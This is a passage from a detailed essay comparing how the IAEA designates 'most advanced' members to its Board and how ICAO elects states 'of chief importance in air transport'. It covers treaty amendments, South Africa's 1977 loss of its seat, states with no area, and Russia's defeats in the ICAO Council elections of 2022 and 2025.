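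Governments can agree on criteria much more easily than on weights, because adding a criterion seems to leave no one worse off. Egypt could ask for heavy-water laboratories to be counted without removing an indicator that Japan or Canada liked. But weights are shares of a fixed total, so raising one means lowering others. Governments also know roughly how they would score and can work out which weights would win them a seat.

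Better data would not end the disagreement, because members would still have to decide how much weight to give reactors, uranium production and other measures. Those weights depend on what the seat is for. Uranium should count heavily if the purpose is to keep suppliers of nuclear material in the agency, while research and safety should count heavily if it is to bring technical experience to the Board. Members had disagreed about the purpose since the 1950s, so they were unlikely to agree on weights.

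A state that beats another on every indicator, however, will rank above it whatever the weights are. The countries with the largest and broadest nuclear programmes are therefore fairly sure of a place under any plausible system, and the arguments are about the last few places.

### Whether to leave the term undefined

It makes sense to leave "most advanced" undefined because nuclear technology changes. A definition written in 1957 would probably have given uranium mining far more importance than the experts did in 1989. Members could correct a definition in the Statute only by amending the treaty, which takes years.

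Leaving "most advanced" vague also lets the Board avoid an annual dispute. A scoring system would require a new ranking every year, and any state that narrowly missed a seat would have reason to contest its score. The Board has avoided even a small step towards ranking states. When the Philippines asked in 1994 for a subdivided list of designated states, the Chair refused, citing a Board decision of 4 July 1958 that the list should be alphabetical and undivided. Another speaker in the debate, which the IAEA published, saw no reason to delay because nobody seemed to object to the states on the list.

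The main objection is that the incumbents judge themselves, with no agreed standard for deciding when another state has overtaken one of them. A 1987 paper by Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Sweden said the Board had the power to "co-opt part of its own members". In 1982 Sweden had said that its nuclear programme entitled it to a designated seat, and that the Board should apply Article VI as it stood, "not in accordance with tradition". Sweden could not prove its case, because without a definition of "most advanced" neither an excluded state nor the Board can show whether the Board chose correctly.

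Members sometimes had a good idea of which countries were missing. A 1995 proposal, supported by five delegations, would have added two seats for global leaders, with an informal understanding that they would go to South Korea and Ukraine. Because these seats would have been new, the Board would not have had to decide whether either country was more advanced than an existing member.

The need for flexibility is a strong reason not to define "most advanced" in the Statute, but a weak reason not to adopt guidelines, which the Board could revise whenever it liked. The risk of annual disputes is a more serious objection, but it applies mainly to total scores. The Board could publish figures for each candidate, such as its number of power reactors, without combining them into a score, and still use its own judgment. It would then be under some pressure to explain why it had designated a country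 with no power reactors and passed over one with more than 20.

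## How the IAEA seats were contested and amended, 1957 to 2026

The Board can decide how to interpret "most advanced", but only an amendment to Article VI of the IAEA Statute can change the number or distribution of seats. Members have amended the article three times. The General Conference approved a fourth amendment in 1999, but it is still not in force.

### The amendment rule

Any member can propose an amendment by sending the text to the Director General at least 90 days before the General Conference considers it. After the Board submits its observations, the amendment needs a two-thirds majority of those present and voting at the General Conference, then acceptance by two-thirds of all IAEA members. It then binds every member, including those that never accepted it.

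The second stage, acceptance by member states, is much harder than the first. Abstentions are not counted in the General Conference vote, but a state that never acts on an amendment has the same effect as one that refuses it. The number of acceptances needed also rises as new members join. No state has a veto, however, so the leading nuclear powers can block an amendment only if many other states also fail to accept it.

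The table shows what each version of the article did to the balance between designated and elected seats, based on Mayhew.

| General Conference approval | Entry into force | Designated seats | Elected seats | Designated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Statute | 1957 | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| 1961 | 1963 | 13 | 12 | 52% |
| 1970 | 1973 | 12 | 22 | 35% |
| 1984 | Around the start of 1990 | 13 | 22 | 37% |
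| 1999 | Not in force | 18 | 25 | 42% |

### Two more elected seats, 1961–63

The original rule treated Africa and the Middle East as one area and guaranteed it one elected seat. Three of the ten elected seats were "floating", meaning they belonged to no particular area. According to South Africa, the states that drafted the Statute had an unwritten understanding that one floating seat would go to Africa and the Middle East and two to Latin America, though not every government had committed to this. In the first election, in 1957, Egypt won the guaranteed seat, but Morocco failed to win a floating one. The South African delegate later said that this had created "a psychological situation of mistrust".

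In 1960 the General Conference asked the Board to draft an amendment. South Africa proposed two more elected seats, and Argentina proposed two more designated ones. The Soviet Union wanted to divide the whole Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. Iraq and Mexico turned South Africa's proposal into the version that passed, with 12 elected seats, including three for Latin America and three for Africa and the Middle East. Every Board member except Argentina said it would vote for this version, though Canada said it would do so "without enthusiasm".

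The General Conference approved the amendment by acclamation in 1961, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African candidate. India called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the Board accepted a British proposal to invite two African states to its meetings without a vote, an arrangement a few members called "second-class membership". The 1962 General Conference also elected no African state, and Ghana and Tunisia then accepted the invitation. The amendment entered into force early in 1963, and Congo and Morocco won seats that autumn. This experience helps explain why members wanted each area's share written into the treaty.

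### A larger Board and more global leaders, 1970–73

The next amendment followed from the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968. States that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA safeguards, so many governments were about to come under the Board's supervision and wanted more influence over its decisions. A 1968 conference of non-nuclear-weapon states called for a Board with a wider range of developing countries, and the General Conference asked for a review of Article VI.

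No member formally had a permanent seat on the Board. Pakistan proposed creating permanent seats for the nuclear-weapon states, arguing that only they could claim them, but few other members agreed. In the same debate, the United States acknowledged that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members".

By June 1970 there were two main plans. One, which grew out of an Italian proposal and had Western support, raised the number of global leaders from five to nine and greatly increased the number of elected seats. The Soviet plan kept five global leaders on a Board of 31. The Soviet Union argued that a smaller Board would give developing countries proportionately more weight. It also had a more direct interest, since Western Europe stood to gain most from the extra seats for global leaders, as Czechoslovakia openly said.

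The Board could not agree and sent five proposals to the General Conference without recommending any, although 20 of its 25 members had spoken in favour of the Western-backed plan. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia tried to reduce the number of global leaders from nine to seven. The General Conference approved the Western-backed plan by 54 votes to 9 (86 per cent), with 13 abstentions.

The amendment entered into force on 1 June 1973. It abolished the special seats for uranium producers and for a supplier of technical assistance, made Africa a separate area, and combined the Middle East with South Asia. West Germany and Italy joined France and the United Kingdom as designated members. But the designated members lost their majority, going from 13 of 25 seats to 12 of 34. Before the amendment, they could have chosen their own successors by voting together, but now they needed votes from elected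 members.

### South Africa loses its seat, 1976–77

South Africa had been a designated member since 1957. *Into the Cold War*, a history of the country's early nuclear programme, traces this to the drafting of the Statute. It draws on the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, who argues that South Africa got "production of source materials" into the definition of "most advanced". Under that wording South Africa, a major uranium producer, could expect to keep a seat. It could not have hoped to win an election, because its racial policies had already isolated it at the United Nations.

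The seat became harder to defend as newly independent African states joined the agency. In September 1976 Zaire told the General Conference that the agency was making apartheid respectable by treating South Africa as a permanent member for Africa, according to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-First Plenary Meeting* (1977). Although some members had reservations, the Conference then adopted without a vote a resolution proposed by 24 states. In the text, found in the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), the Conference asked the Board to review South Africa's annual designation on the grounds that the apartheid government could not represent Africa and that South Africa and the rest of the continent did not cooperate at all on nuclear energy. It did not question the country's technical standing.

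South Africa replied the same day, in a statement published as the IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976). It argued that the Board could consider only nuclear technology, the production of source materials and location, and that no General Conference resolution could change this. It warned that the agency could ignore its Statute "only at the risk of its own destruction".

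In June 1977 the Board designated Egypt as the most advanced member in Africa. The choice is hard to defend on technical grounds. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1984), which records the decision, also lists South Africa's pilot uranium enrichment plant, 20-megawatt research reactor, reactor fuel plant, and production of about 6,000 tonnes of uranium a year by the early 1980s. The enrichment plant had started operating in 1975, according to *Into the Cold War*, and South Africa was building a nuclear power station at Koeberg in 1977. Egypt had a small research reactor and no nuclear power station.

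At the General Conference that September, South Africa's delegate protested that the Board had acted illegally and that nobody had even suggested South Africa failed the test in Article VI, according to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1978). South Africa was right about the wording, because the article gives a seat to the most advanced member in an area and does not require that member to speak for its neighbours. The resolution's supporters could answer that a rule based on areas makes little sense if the whole area rejects the state sitting in its place. That is a good argument for changing the rule, but the Board was still bound by the existing one.

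The case shows that a technical criterion can protect an unpopular state for a long time. The IAEA's plenary would probably never have elected South Africa, but the country kept its Board seat for twenty years, until enough Board members wanted it gone. The Board could then give the seat to Egypt without amending anything, because "most advanced" had no definition and nobody could appeal. Egypt benefited from the lack of a requirement it had supported in 1956, when it argued that states claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it.

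A strict scoring system would have made it much harder to remove South Africa's apartheid government from the Board, which weakens the case for such a system on grounds of fairness. It would also have given South Africa credit for its pilot enrichment plant. The country's delegate assured the 1977 Conference that it had no intention of making a nuclear explosive, but *Into the Cold War* recounts that the plant went on to supply highly enriched uranium for a weapons programme.

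The General Conference rejected the South African delegate's credentials in 1979. South Africa returned to the Board after apartheid and was a designated member again by 2006. It chaired the Board in 2016–17, for the first time since 1959, according to SAnews' *SA elected as chair of IAEA Board of Governors* (2016). South Africa led the rest of Africa in nuclear technology throughout, so technology does not explain why it lost the seat or regained it.

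### A seat for China, 1984

The People's Republic of China joined the IAEA in 1984, and everyone accepted that it should have a designated seat. The Board "unanimously and even without any discussion" recommended an amendment raising the number of global leaders from nine to ten, and the General Conference approved it that year. The amendment took more than five years to collect enough acceptances, but China has sat on the Board since 1984.

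The old wording already left room for China, because the formula does not fix the total number of designated seats. Of the 12 designated members before 1984, six came from North America and Western Europe and so had to be among the nine global leaders. The other three global places could go to the Soviet Union, Japan and India, for example. Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific would then each need a leader of their own.

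If China takes India's place among the nine global leaders, the Middle East and South Asia has no global leader, so India keeps a seat as the leader of that area. That makes nine global leaders and four area leaders, 13 in all, and no state has to leave. With the amendment in force, India could return to the global group, and the total would still be 13 (ten global leaders and three area leaders). If the Board reasoned this way, the amendment mattered less for China's seat than for India's rank. Because the Board's list was alphabetical, it would not have shown the change in the meantime.

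Pakistan pointed out that members had failed for seven years to agree on more elected seats for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia, but had then agreed almost at once on a designated seat for China. China's seat was easier to agree on partly because the change was small, and adding a single universally recognized nuclear power did not threaten anyone. But the contrast also suggests that the leading states did not object to a larger Board as such.

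### The long dispute over elected seats

The campaign for more elected seats began in 1977, when Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed adding three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members (23 per cent) but only 15 per cent of the Board's seats. Pakistan calculated that a state in either area waited over nine years on average for a turn on the Board, compared with less than six years elsewhere.

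The United States answered that technological advancement and financial support for the agency should count alongside geography. Bangladesh accused it of inventing a new definition of equitable geographical distribution. Niger replied that it would be absurd if areas that included the main uranium producers could not make themselves heard. This was a fair point, since Article VI, which the United States supported, expressly counts uranium production. The sponsors then reduced their request to one more seat for each area but still could not get agreement.

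In a 1987 paper on proposals for a Board of 44, the United States raised practical objections to expansion. It warned that a larger Board would cost more, find it harder to reach consensus, rely more on bargaining between blocs, and begin to turn from an executive into a legislature. Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Sweden replied that a larger Board would be more transparent and would bring in capable states that had no regular place. Both sides had interests at stake, since the United States already had a secure seat and the five European states were competing for too few seats.

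Belgium had been unusually frank about another condition in 1985. It said that no reform had a chance, however regrettable that might seem, unless it preserved the "blocking third", the group of votes large enough to defeat a decision that needs two-thirds. The argument about the Board's efficiency was therefore also about who could block its decisions.

The Board Chair's 1997 package included the designation criteria. It would also have abolished the separate category of global leaders and assigned all 17 designated seats to areas, including four to Western Europe, three to the Far East and two to North America. With 24 elected seats, the Board would have had 41 members. The African Group and Morocco made rival proposals, and the General Conference endorsed none of them.

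### The 1999 amendment and the list of areas

The hardest part of the package was a list placing every member state in an area. The Chair argued that the list was unavoidable because a state outside all the areas could not serve on the Board, which would violate sovereign equality. His draft list, which the IAEA published, placed Israel in the Middle East and South Asia with Iran, Iraq and Syria. He stressed that the list was only for elections.

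When the Egyptian delegate won an early election, the Israeli delegate protested that an Arab governor would never represent Israel's interests, according to JTA's *Israel Protests Naming of Egyptian to Atomic Energy Organization*. By the 1990s, the Arab states were the ones objecting to sharing a group with Israel. Kuwait wrote on their behalf in 1998 that they could accept "any solution" that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a comprehensive peace.

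Japan produced a new text that year, and in June 1999 Slovenia, which then chaired the Board, proposed the change that made agreement possible. The amendment would enter into force only after the Board had adopted a list assigning every member to an area and the General Conference had confirmed it, each by 90 per cent of those present and voting. Any later change to the list would need consensus in every area it affected. On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved the amendment, which provides for 43 Board members, 18 designated and 25 elected. The Conference's President declared the "long-standing problem" resolved.

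If all 35 Board members vote, four votes against are enough to defeat the list. In a General Conference where 180 members vote, 19 are enough, about the number of Arab members. The Arab states could support the amendment in 1999 because they could still keep Israel out of their area afterwards. The clause that made approval possible is therefore also a large part of why the amendment has not entered into force. No list has been put to a vote. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft existed, some said that even having one would be too sensitive, and others said that there were several.

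The amendment is also far from meeting the ordinary requirement, with 68 of the 120 acceptances it needed in 2025. It gained eight acceptances between 2017 and 2025, or one a year. The number required rose slightly faster, from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, so at this pace the amendment will never enter into force. With Timor-Leste as the 182nd member, the number required will rise to 122.

The current distribution of elected seats took effect in 1973. The Board then had 34 seats for 103 member states, or one for every three. It now has 35 for about 180, or one for every five. The amendment would bring this to about one for every four. It would also raise the designated members' share of the Board from 37 to 42 per cent, even though the reform began as a demand for more elected seats.

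### Arealess States

Without a list, each area group decides whom to admit. The IAEA's staff have no say, and a group does not have to accept a state just because it is in the region. Members that no group has admitted are called arealess States. They cannot stand for the elected seats, all of which belong to one or more areas. In principle the Board could still designate one of them among the ten global leaders, whose seats are open to members from anywhere, but this would help very few.

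In August 2023 Kazakhstan circulated a list of 17 arealess States (those belonging to no area group), including Israel, Cambodia, Nepal, Uzbekistan and several Pacific island States. Kazakhstan is the world's largest uranium producer and said in 2021 that it had been trying to join a group for 30 years. The General Conference could not order the groups to admit anyone, but in September 2023 it voted by 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage them to show "appropriate flexibility".

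A group of sympathetic states has since made two proposals. Under the first, a regional group that had left an application unanswered would give up one of its elected seats once so that a state without an area could stand for election. The second assigned each of the 17 states to an area. It put Israel in Western Europe and Kazakhstan in Eastern Europe, whereas the 1997 draft had put both in the Middle East and South Asia. Neither proposal has made progress.

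Kazakhstan got further by threatening to disrupt an election. Just before the 2025 General Conference, it nominated itself for the Far East seat, which the Far East group had apparently intended for the Philippines. After intensive negotiations, some of them on the plenary floor, the group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless a member objected before the Board's November meeting. Kazakhstan reportedly asked the group to consider the two countries separately, so that any member that wanted to keep Kazakhstan out would have to say so. The group then admitted Kazakhstan.

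A Central Asian country that borders Russia now belongs to the IAEA's Far East area. This is geographically odd but workable, and it shows that an area group is more like a club than a region. In September 2026, twelve States still had no area. Most of them have not accepted the 1999 amendment, although it is the only existing text that would guarantee them one.

### The charge of quasi-permanent membership

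Iran has objected to the designated seats themselves. From 2015 it complained at the General Conference that the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states left the Conference, the more representative body, subordinate to a Board that most members could never join. The United Kingdom replied that the Board was "the Agency's highest policy-making body". The United States said the 1999 resolution was the appropriate way to change the Board's composition.

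Iran had its own reasons for wanting a weaker Board, which had reported it to the UN Security Council in 2006. But Iran's description of the designated seats is largely accurate. Most of the designated members are the same as twenty years ago, and the United States had spoken of de facto permanent members in 1969. "Self-perpetuating" needs some qualification, because the designated states have not had a majority of the Board since 1973 and need elected members' support to be renewed, though they have had little trouble getting it.

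The British reply did not address the complaint, because who sits on the Board matters more when the Board is powerful. The American reply was stronger, because states that want a different Board have a lawful procedure for changing it and most have not used it. But the 1999 amendment would not satisfy Iran, which wants a different structure rather than five more designated seats.

Russia is the hardest recent test of how secure these seats are. The Board designated it in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and again in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The protest by the European Union, Ukraine and others in June 2026 rested on a government's conduct, as the African states' case against South Africa had. In 1977 such an argument had been enough for the Board to disregard Article VI.A.1.

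The wording probably would not stop a determined majority now either. If the Board refused to designate Russia, Eastern Europe would need a new leader, and Ukraine, with its large nuclear power industry, would have a good claim. But a majority against Russia would be much harder to find. Almost all of Africa opposed South Africa, as did a General Conference resolution, and South Africa held its seat only as the leader of an area. Russia is a nuclear-weapon state and one of the world's main builders of reactors. Western governments also have to consider that if the Board can remove Russia for its conduct, it could later remove one of them.

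## How ICAO elects "States of chief importance in air transport"

The IAEA Board kept designating Russia for a seat after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the ICAO Assembly twice refused to elect Russia to the Council. Neither organization's treaty makes a state's conduct a condition for a seat, but at ICAO all the member states choose the leading states by secret ballot.

### What Article 50(b) requires

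The Assembly elects the whole Council. Article 50(b) of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* requires it to give "adequate representation" to:

- the states "of chief importance in air transport"
- other states that make the largest contribution to facilities for international air navigation, such as radio aids and weather services
- other states whose election ensures that the Council represents all the major geographic areas of the world

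Article 50(b) guarantees the leading states less than the IAEA's rule does. It protects groups of states, so no single state can claim a seat under it, and it does not specify how many seats each group should have.

Article 50(b) also doesn't list the geographic areas, so a state can stand for election without first being admitted to a regional group. ICAO therefore has no equivalent of the IAEA member states that belong to no area.

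### Rival plans at Chicago, 1944

Several delegations at the Chicago Conference had their own plans for the Council. Tourtellot (1981), in *Membership Criteria for the ICAO Council*, reconstructs them from the conference's proceedings. (Tourtellot was a lawyer at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines.)

The United States proposed a 15-seat Council in which named leading powers would have had nine of the 15 votes. The United States, the Soviet Union and the British Commonwealth would have had two seats each, and Brazil, China and France one each. Another three seats would have gone to Europe, two to Latin America, and one to Africa and Asia together.

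This plan avoided having to define a leading state, but it would have become outdated. The Soviet Union had declined its invitation to Chicago and did not join the Council until 1971. By then West Germany and Japan, both enemies in 1944, already had seats as states of chief importance.

Canada proposed a Council of 12, with eight members from the most important aviation states and four that the Assembly would elect from other regions. Cuba and Mexico preferred a Council of 15 and a single election, in which the Assembly would give adequate representation to both the most developed states and the different regions. Portugal suggested choosing the states that had "attained the largest development in civil aviation". Tourtellot points out that this could have meant the states that had progressed most from where they started, so a small country with a fast-growing airline might have qualified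 ahead of a large one.

Australia came closest to a definition, dividing the leading states into four kinds: the largest operators, the "users" of aviation, the countries that had pioneered it, and those that contributed to aircraft design and engineering. Tourtellot liked this plan because it separated the manufacturers from everyone else. A few countries dominated the market for commercial aircraft, and giving them their own seats might have left more places for states like Australia, which had important airlines but no aircraft industry.

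The conference settled on 21 members and the three groups in Article 50(b). It used the same formula for the Interim Council, which ran a provisional organization until the Convention came into force. The text of that arrangement, the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* (reproduced by Lawphil), also barred members' representatives from having an active role or financial interest in an international airline. This was sensible, since some states would hold seats because of their airlines.

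At Chicago, the delegates' Executive Committee unanimously agreed to give eight seats to the states of chief importance, five to the providers of facilities and eight to geographic representation. In 1947 the first Assembly moved two seats from the geographic group to the providers of facilities, making the split eight, seven and six.

The candidate lists in ICAO's *Supporting Documentation for the Election of Four Additional Member States* (2026) show that eleven states competed in the first election for the eight seats in Part One, the ballot for states of chief importance. Belgium, Brazil, Canada, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States won. Argentina, Australia and China lost, but all three then won seats in Part Two, the ballot for providers of facilities.

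### How the three ballots work

The Assembly's rules of procedure turn the three groups into three elections, which take place in this order:

1. Soon after the session opens, the Assembly fixes the maximum number of seats for each part. The outgoing Council recommends a split.
2. States that want to stand in Part One or Part Two have 48 hours from the opening to notify ICAO's Secretary General.
3. The Assembly votes on Part One within four days of the opening, and on Part Two immediately afterwards. A state that loses in Part One automatically becomes a candidate in Part Two unless it has opted out.
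4. The President of the Assembly then allows about 48 hours for new candidatures. Any state without a seat can stand in Part Three, the ballot for geographic representation, including one that has already lost twice.

Candidates therefore decide for themselves, at least initially, whether they are of chief importance, and no committee checks the claim. A state also risks little by standing in an earlier part of the election, since it can still stand in a later one if it loses. In 1947, all nine candidates in Part Three had just lost in Part Two, and six of them won seats on the Council.

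Each state may vote for as many candidates as there are seats, or fewer. To win, a candidate needs votes from more than half of the states voting, which is 93 if 185 states vote. If more candidates reach a majority than there are seats, those with the most votes win. If fewer do, the rules provide for further ballots among the remaining candidates.

A candidate needs a majority even when there are only as many candidates as seats, so a state can vote against a candidate by leaving its name off the ballot, without supporting another. For decades this had no effect on the result, but some states used it to show displeasure. Tourtellot gives the figures for two elections in which ten candidates stood for the ten seats in Part One. In 1977, Canada received 110 of 119 votes and Australia only 93. In 1980, France received 122 of 127 votes, while the United States, the world's leading aviation power,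 received 107 because 20 states left it off their ballots.

A seat is also expensive, because the Council meets through most of the year and each member must pay for a full-time delegation in Montréal. Some small states therefore take turns holding a seat. Denmark, Norway and Sweden have shared one since the 1940s, and the Benelux, Central American and Maghreb countries made similar arrangements in the 1970s.

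### What counts as "chief importance"

Tourtellot asked whether "chief importance" meant the most far-flung airlines, the most international passengers or the largest aircraft industry. The Chicago delegates apparently expected much the same countries to rank highest on each measure, and left the Assembly to interpret the phrase. Neither the Convention nor the rules of procedure set a traffic threshold or require candidates to submit figures.

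The measures sometimes give conflicting results, as they did for Australia. Tourtellot noted that Australia made hardly any aircraft, lay far from the main air routes, and had an airline that carried fewer passengers than most in western Europe. In its favour, Australia depended on aviation more than most countries because of its size and remoteness, and it had helped to found ICAO. Tourtellot thought that such considerations should either become official criteria or stop counting.

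In 1981 Tourtellot proposed a new Article 50(b), which would have abolished Part Two because long-range aircraft no longer had to stop so often to refuel. The Council would have had a fifth as many members as ICAO, up to a limit of 35. Two-fifths of its seats would have gone to leading states, split equally between leaders in aviation technology and manufacturing and leaders in air transport. With today's 193 ICAO members, the Council would have 35 seats, including 14 for leading states, seven of each kind.

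This would have specified which two qualities counted but not how to measure them, so a state with a mid-sized airline would have been no easier to classify. Tourtellot expected little resistance to the change because no obvious group of states would lose by it. But the three groups in Article 50(b) are the same today as in 1944.

The lack of a definition causes less trouble at ICAO than at the IAEA. A state that thinks it deserves a place in Part One can stand for it and make its case to the whole membership. If it loses, it knows by how many votes, and it can try again in three years. The Assembly doesn't claim to rank the candidates, so it doesn't need to show that it ranked them correctly. But this arrangement works only if states are willing to stand against the incumbents.

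### The Part One record

Until the mid-1970s, states sometimes displaced one another. Fifteen states stood for the eight Part One seats in 1956 and thirteen in 1959, and Belgium and Mexico lost both times. The Scandinavian countries, which run a joint airline, shared a Part One seat from 1956 until 1968, when Japan stood for Part One and Denmark moved down to Part Two.

The last two contests followed the arrival of the Soviet Union, which entered Part One in 1971. Ten states stood for nine seats that year, and Australia lost. Two years later the Council was enlarged, adding a seat to Part One, and the Netherlands took it unopposed. Australia stood again in 1974 and regained its seat, displacing the Netherlands.

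In each of the 17 regular elections since 1977, Part One has had exactly as many candidates as seats. The same ten states stood every time through 2001: Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union (later Russia), the United Kingdom and the United States. China joined them in 2004, and the list of candidates has not changed since.

China had been in Part Two since 1974. Its promotion to Part One in 2004 did not displace any other state, because the Assembly moved one seat from Part Two to Part One. An enlargement in 2003 had given the Council 10 seats in Part One, 13 in Part Two and 13 in Part Three, and the Assembly changed this to 11, 12 and 13. The IAEA had needed a treaty amendment to add a global leader seat for China, but the ICAO Assembly needed only an ordinary decision at the start of its session.

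The table shows how the split has changed, based on ICAO's account of the elections.

| Period | Council seats | Part One | Part Two | Part Three | Part One share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1947 | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 38% |
| From 1962 | 27 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 33% |
| From 1973 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 33% |
| From 1980 | 33 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 30% |
| From 2004 | 36 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 31% |
| After the 2022 and 2025 elections | 36 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 28% |
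| From November 2026 | 40 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 25% |

On a Council of 21, the eight Part One members could have denied an annex its two-thirds majority by voting together. They lost that power in 1962, when their share fell to nine of 27 seats, because the other 18 members could then provide exactly two-thirds of the votes.

Part Two elections also became uncontested, with as many candidates as seats at every regular election from 1995 to 2022. One of those seats went to Denmark in 1995, Norway in 1998, Sweden in 2001, Finland in 2004 and Iceland in 2007, and then to the same five countries in the same order. Denmark began the third round in 2025. Iceland may well provide important facilities for flights across the North Atlantic, but the largest contributors to air navigation do not change every three years in step with a Nordic rotation. As with the fourth Western European seat at the IAEA,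 diplomatic arrangements determine who fills a seat that is defined in technical terms.

As a result, most of the competition has been in Part Three, where 17 states stood for 13 seats in 2007, and it is mainly among countries that have never had a chance in Part One. Tourtellot anticipated this problem in 1981. Only four African states had been independent at the end of the Second World War, but by 1981 Africa had a third of the world's countries, and most of them could reach the Council only through Part Three.

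The fixed list in Part One has also become a poorer guide to which states matter most in aviation. India, now one of the largest aviation markets, lost in Part One in 1956 and has stood in Part Two ever since. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar have some of the biggest long-haul airlines but sit on the Council as geographic representatives. They probably haven't pushed for Part One seats because they already have the same vote as a Part One member, and challenging an incumbent would lose them some goodwill and gain them little beyond the title.

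### Russia's defeat in 2022

On 1 October 2022 the usual eleven states stood for the eleven seats in Part One. Ten won, but Russia received only 80 of the 86 votes it needed, FlightGlobal reported.

Russia asked for another vote. The President of the Assembly, Poppy Khoza of South Africa, called the situation "unprecedented", and the French representative replied that in France, "if we don't like the result, we don't ask for another vote", according to NDTV. Russia had quite a good argument under the rules. Rule 60 provides that if too few candidates get a majority, "there shall be another ballot" to fill the remaining places, limited to the candidates who fell short. Russia was the only such candidate, and it needed six more votes.

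The Assembly got around this by reducing Part One to ten seats, which left no place for Russia to contest, and adding one seat to Part Three. This is defensible, since the rules let the Assembly fix a "maximum" for each part and do not require it to fill every seat. Repeated ballots on a single candidate whom most voters had rejected could also have gone on for a long time. But the Assembly had already fixed the maximum at eleven, and changed it only after it knew who had lost.

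The decision also suited the states that wanted a seat in Part Three, because the extra place meant all fourteen candidates could win. The Assembly agreed that the transfer was exceptional and would not set a precedent.

Ukraine's delegation told the Assembly that the war had destroyed airports, runways and the An-225, the world's largest cargo aircraft. It also recalled Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Other accusations concerned Russia's treatment of foreign aircraft, including its registration of aircraft that were also registered elsewhere, according to ch-aviation's *Russia loses ICAO governing council re-election bid*. Article 18 of the Convention does not allow an aircraft to have two valid registrations.

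Russia accused several countries of trying to use ICAO "as an instrument of political pressure", and wanted the Assembly to condemn the closure of national airspace to Russian aircraft. Russia's aviation regulator, Rosaviatsia, called the vote "political and temporary" and said the country remained a full member of ICAO and would continue to work with it.

### Three defeats in 2025

Russia tried again at the next Assembly, this time in all three parts. On 27 September 2025 it received 87 of the 93 votes it needed in Part One, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025). A Russian representative immediately asked for a repeat vote, but the Assembly refused. Russia then lost in Part Two, where 13 states stood for 12 seats.

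The Assembly again moved the empty Part One seat to Part Three, although it had agreed in 2022 that the transfer would not set a precedent. Fifteen states stood for the 14 seats in Part Three, and Russia lost for the third time. The results in AVIONEWS's *ICAO Council* (2025) show that every other candidate in all three parts won.

| Part One vote | Votes for Russia | Votes needed | States voting | Russia's share |
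|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 80 | 86 | 170 or 171 | 47% |
| 2025 | 87 | 93 | 184 or 185 | 47% |

(The number of states voting follows from the number of votes needed.)

Russia cited growing support from the BRICS group and from countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. It gained seven votes, but more states voted in 2025, so its share stayed the same. That share was still large for a state that had been at war for over three years, and Russia could easily have won. If ICAO gave seats to the candidates with the most votes, without requiring a majority, Russia would have kept its Part One seat both times.

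Russia's opponents concentrated on aviation. Bulin's *Russia was not admitted to the Council* reports that, before the vote, a European Commission spokeswoman called it unacceptable to seat a state that "endangers the safety of air passengers and violates international rules" on the body that enforces those rules. By then the ICAO Council had blamed Russia for shooting down MH17. The transport ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania appealed jointly to ICAO's members, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *Russia blocked from ICAO Council*. The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called the Russians "the most aggressive abuser and violator" of international agreements. Russia's transport ministry replied that excluding Russia damaged ICAO's authority and effectiveness, and that the organization should work by broad consensus, not for "narrow political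 interests".

None of these opponents argued that Russia had stopped being important in air transport. Like South Africa at the IAEA in 1977, it lost its seat because of its conduct. But ICAO's decision is much easier to reconcile with the treaty, because Article 50(b) protects the states of chief importance only as a group, and ten of them are still on the Council. Several of the complaints also concerned rules that the Council writes and supervises, so they were relevant to whether Russia should sit on the Council.

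The procedure also made Russia easier to remove than it would be at the IAEA, where a majority of the Board would have to agree to designate another state. At ICAO, governments only had to leave Russia off a secret ballot, without giving a reason or agreeing on a replacement.

Russia has not left ICAO. It still votes in the Assembly and must deal with annexes that it has no vote in adopting. Its exclusion does not seem to have changed its behaviour much, since members were still accusing it of interfering with satellite navigation in 2025, which it denies. This single case suggests that a leading state may stay in an organization after losing its seat if leaving would be worse. A country with international flights has strong reasons to remain in the system that requires other countries to recognize its aircraft and pilots.

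### From 21 seats to 40

The Assembly can change the split between the three parts whenever it holds a regular election, but changing the Council's size requires a treaty amendment. Two-thirds of the Assembly must vote for the amendment, and then at least two-thirds of member states must ratify it. The Assembly sets the exact number of ratifications required when it adopts the amendment.

ICAO has enlarged the Council five times.

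| Enlargement | Adopted | In force | Delay | Where the new seats went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 27 | June 1961 | 1962 | About a year | One to Part One, two to Part Two, three to Part Three |
| 27 to 30 | March 1971 | January 1973 | 1 year 10 months | One to each part |
| 30 to 33 | October 1974 | February 1980 | 5 years 4 months | One to Part Two, two to Part Three |
| 33 to 36 | October 1990 | November 2002 | 12 years 1 month | Two to Part Two, one to Part Three |
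| 36 to 40 | 2016 | June 2026 | Nearly 10 years | Four to Part Three |

The long delays are probably due more to inertia than to opposition. An amendment that added four members to the Air Navigation Commission, a body of technical experts, took even longer, from 1989 to 2005, though probably few governments objected to it. Most states gain nothing in particular from ratifying quickly, and ratification often has to compete for parliamentary time.

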